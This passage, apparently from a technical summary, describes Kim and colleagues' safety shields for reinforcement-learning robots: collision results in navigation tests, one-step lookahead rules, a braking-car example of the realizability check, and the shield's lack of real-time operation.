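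In the navigation tests, a well-trained agent collided in 3% of its runs without a shield and in none with one. Its success rate rose from 87% to 92% with the full set of rules and the solver that stays close to the agent's choice. An agent without access to the laser readings collided in 78% of its runs. The collision rules alone reduced this to zero, but with the full shield the agent still collided in about 1% of its runs. Kim and colleagues attribute these collisions to obstacles that the lasers did not detect, and suggest adding more lasers. Realizability guarantees that some action obeys the rules, but the rules can only refer to what the robot measures.

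The method takes its time step as given. The robot turns by a chosen angle, then moves a chosen distance, and the rules prevent a collision during that step. They account for the area the robot sweeps while turning and for obstacles along its path, as well as its position at the end of the step. But they look only one step ahead, which is enough because the model has no inertia and the robot can stop at once.

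The car's safety rule must account for more than the next time step. Suppose it only forbids crossing the line within the next half second. At 20 m/s and 12 metres from the line, the car can satisfy this rule by braking, because it then covers 9.5 metres. At the next reading, however, it is 2.5 metres from the line at 18 m/s, and no action can stop it in time. The realizability check would rightly reject this rule. It would also reject the correct rule, which requires enough stopping distance after every step, unless the designer excluded the states from which the car can no longer stop. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the check can be too cautious because it covers all states, including those that a shielded system never reaches.

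Their shield also does not yet run in real time. If the solver for the closest safe action exceeds its time limit, the shield falls back on any action that satisfies the rules, but finding one also takes time. The simulated robot waits during this computation. A real robot would keep moving, so its rules would also have to account for the delay.
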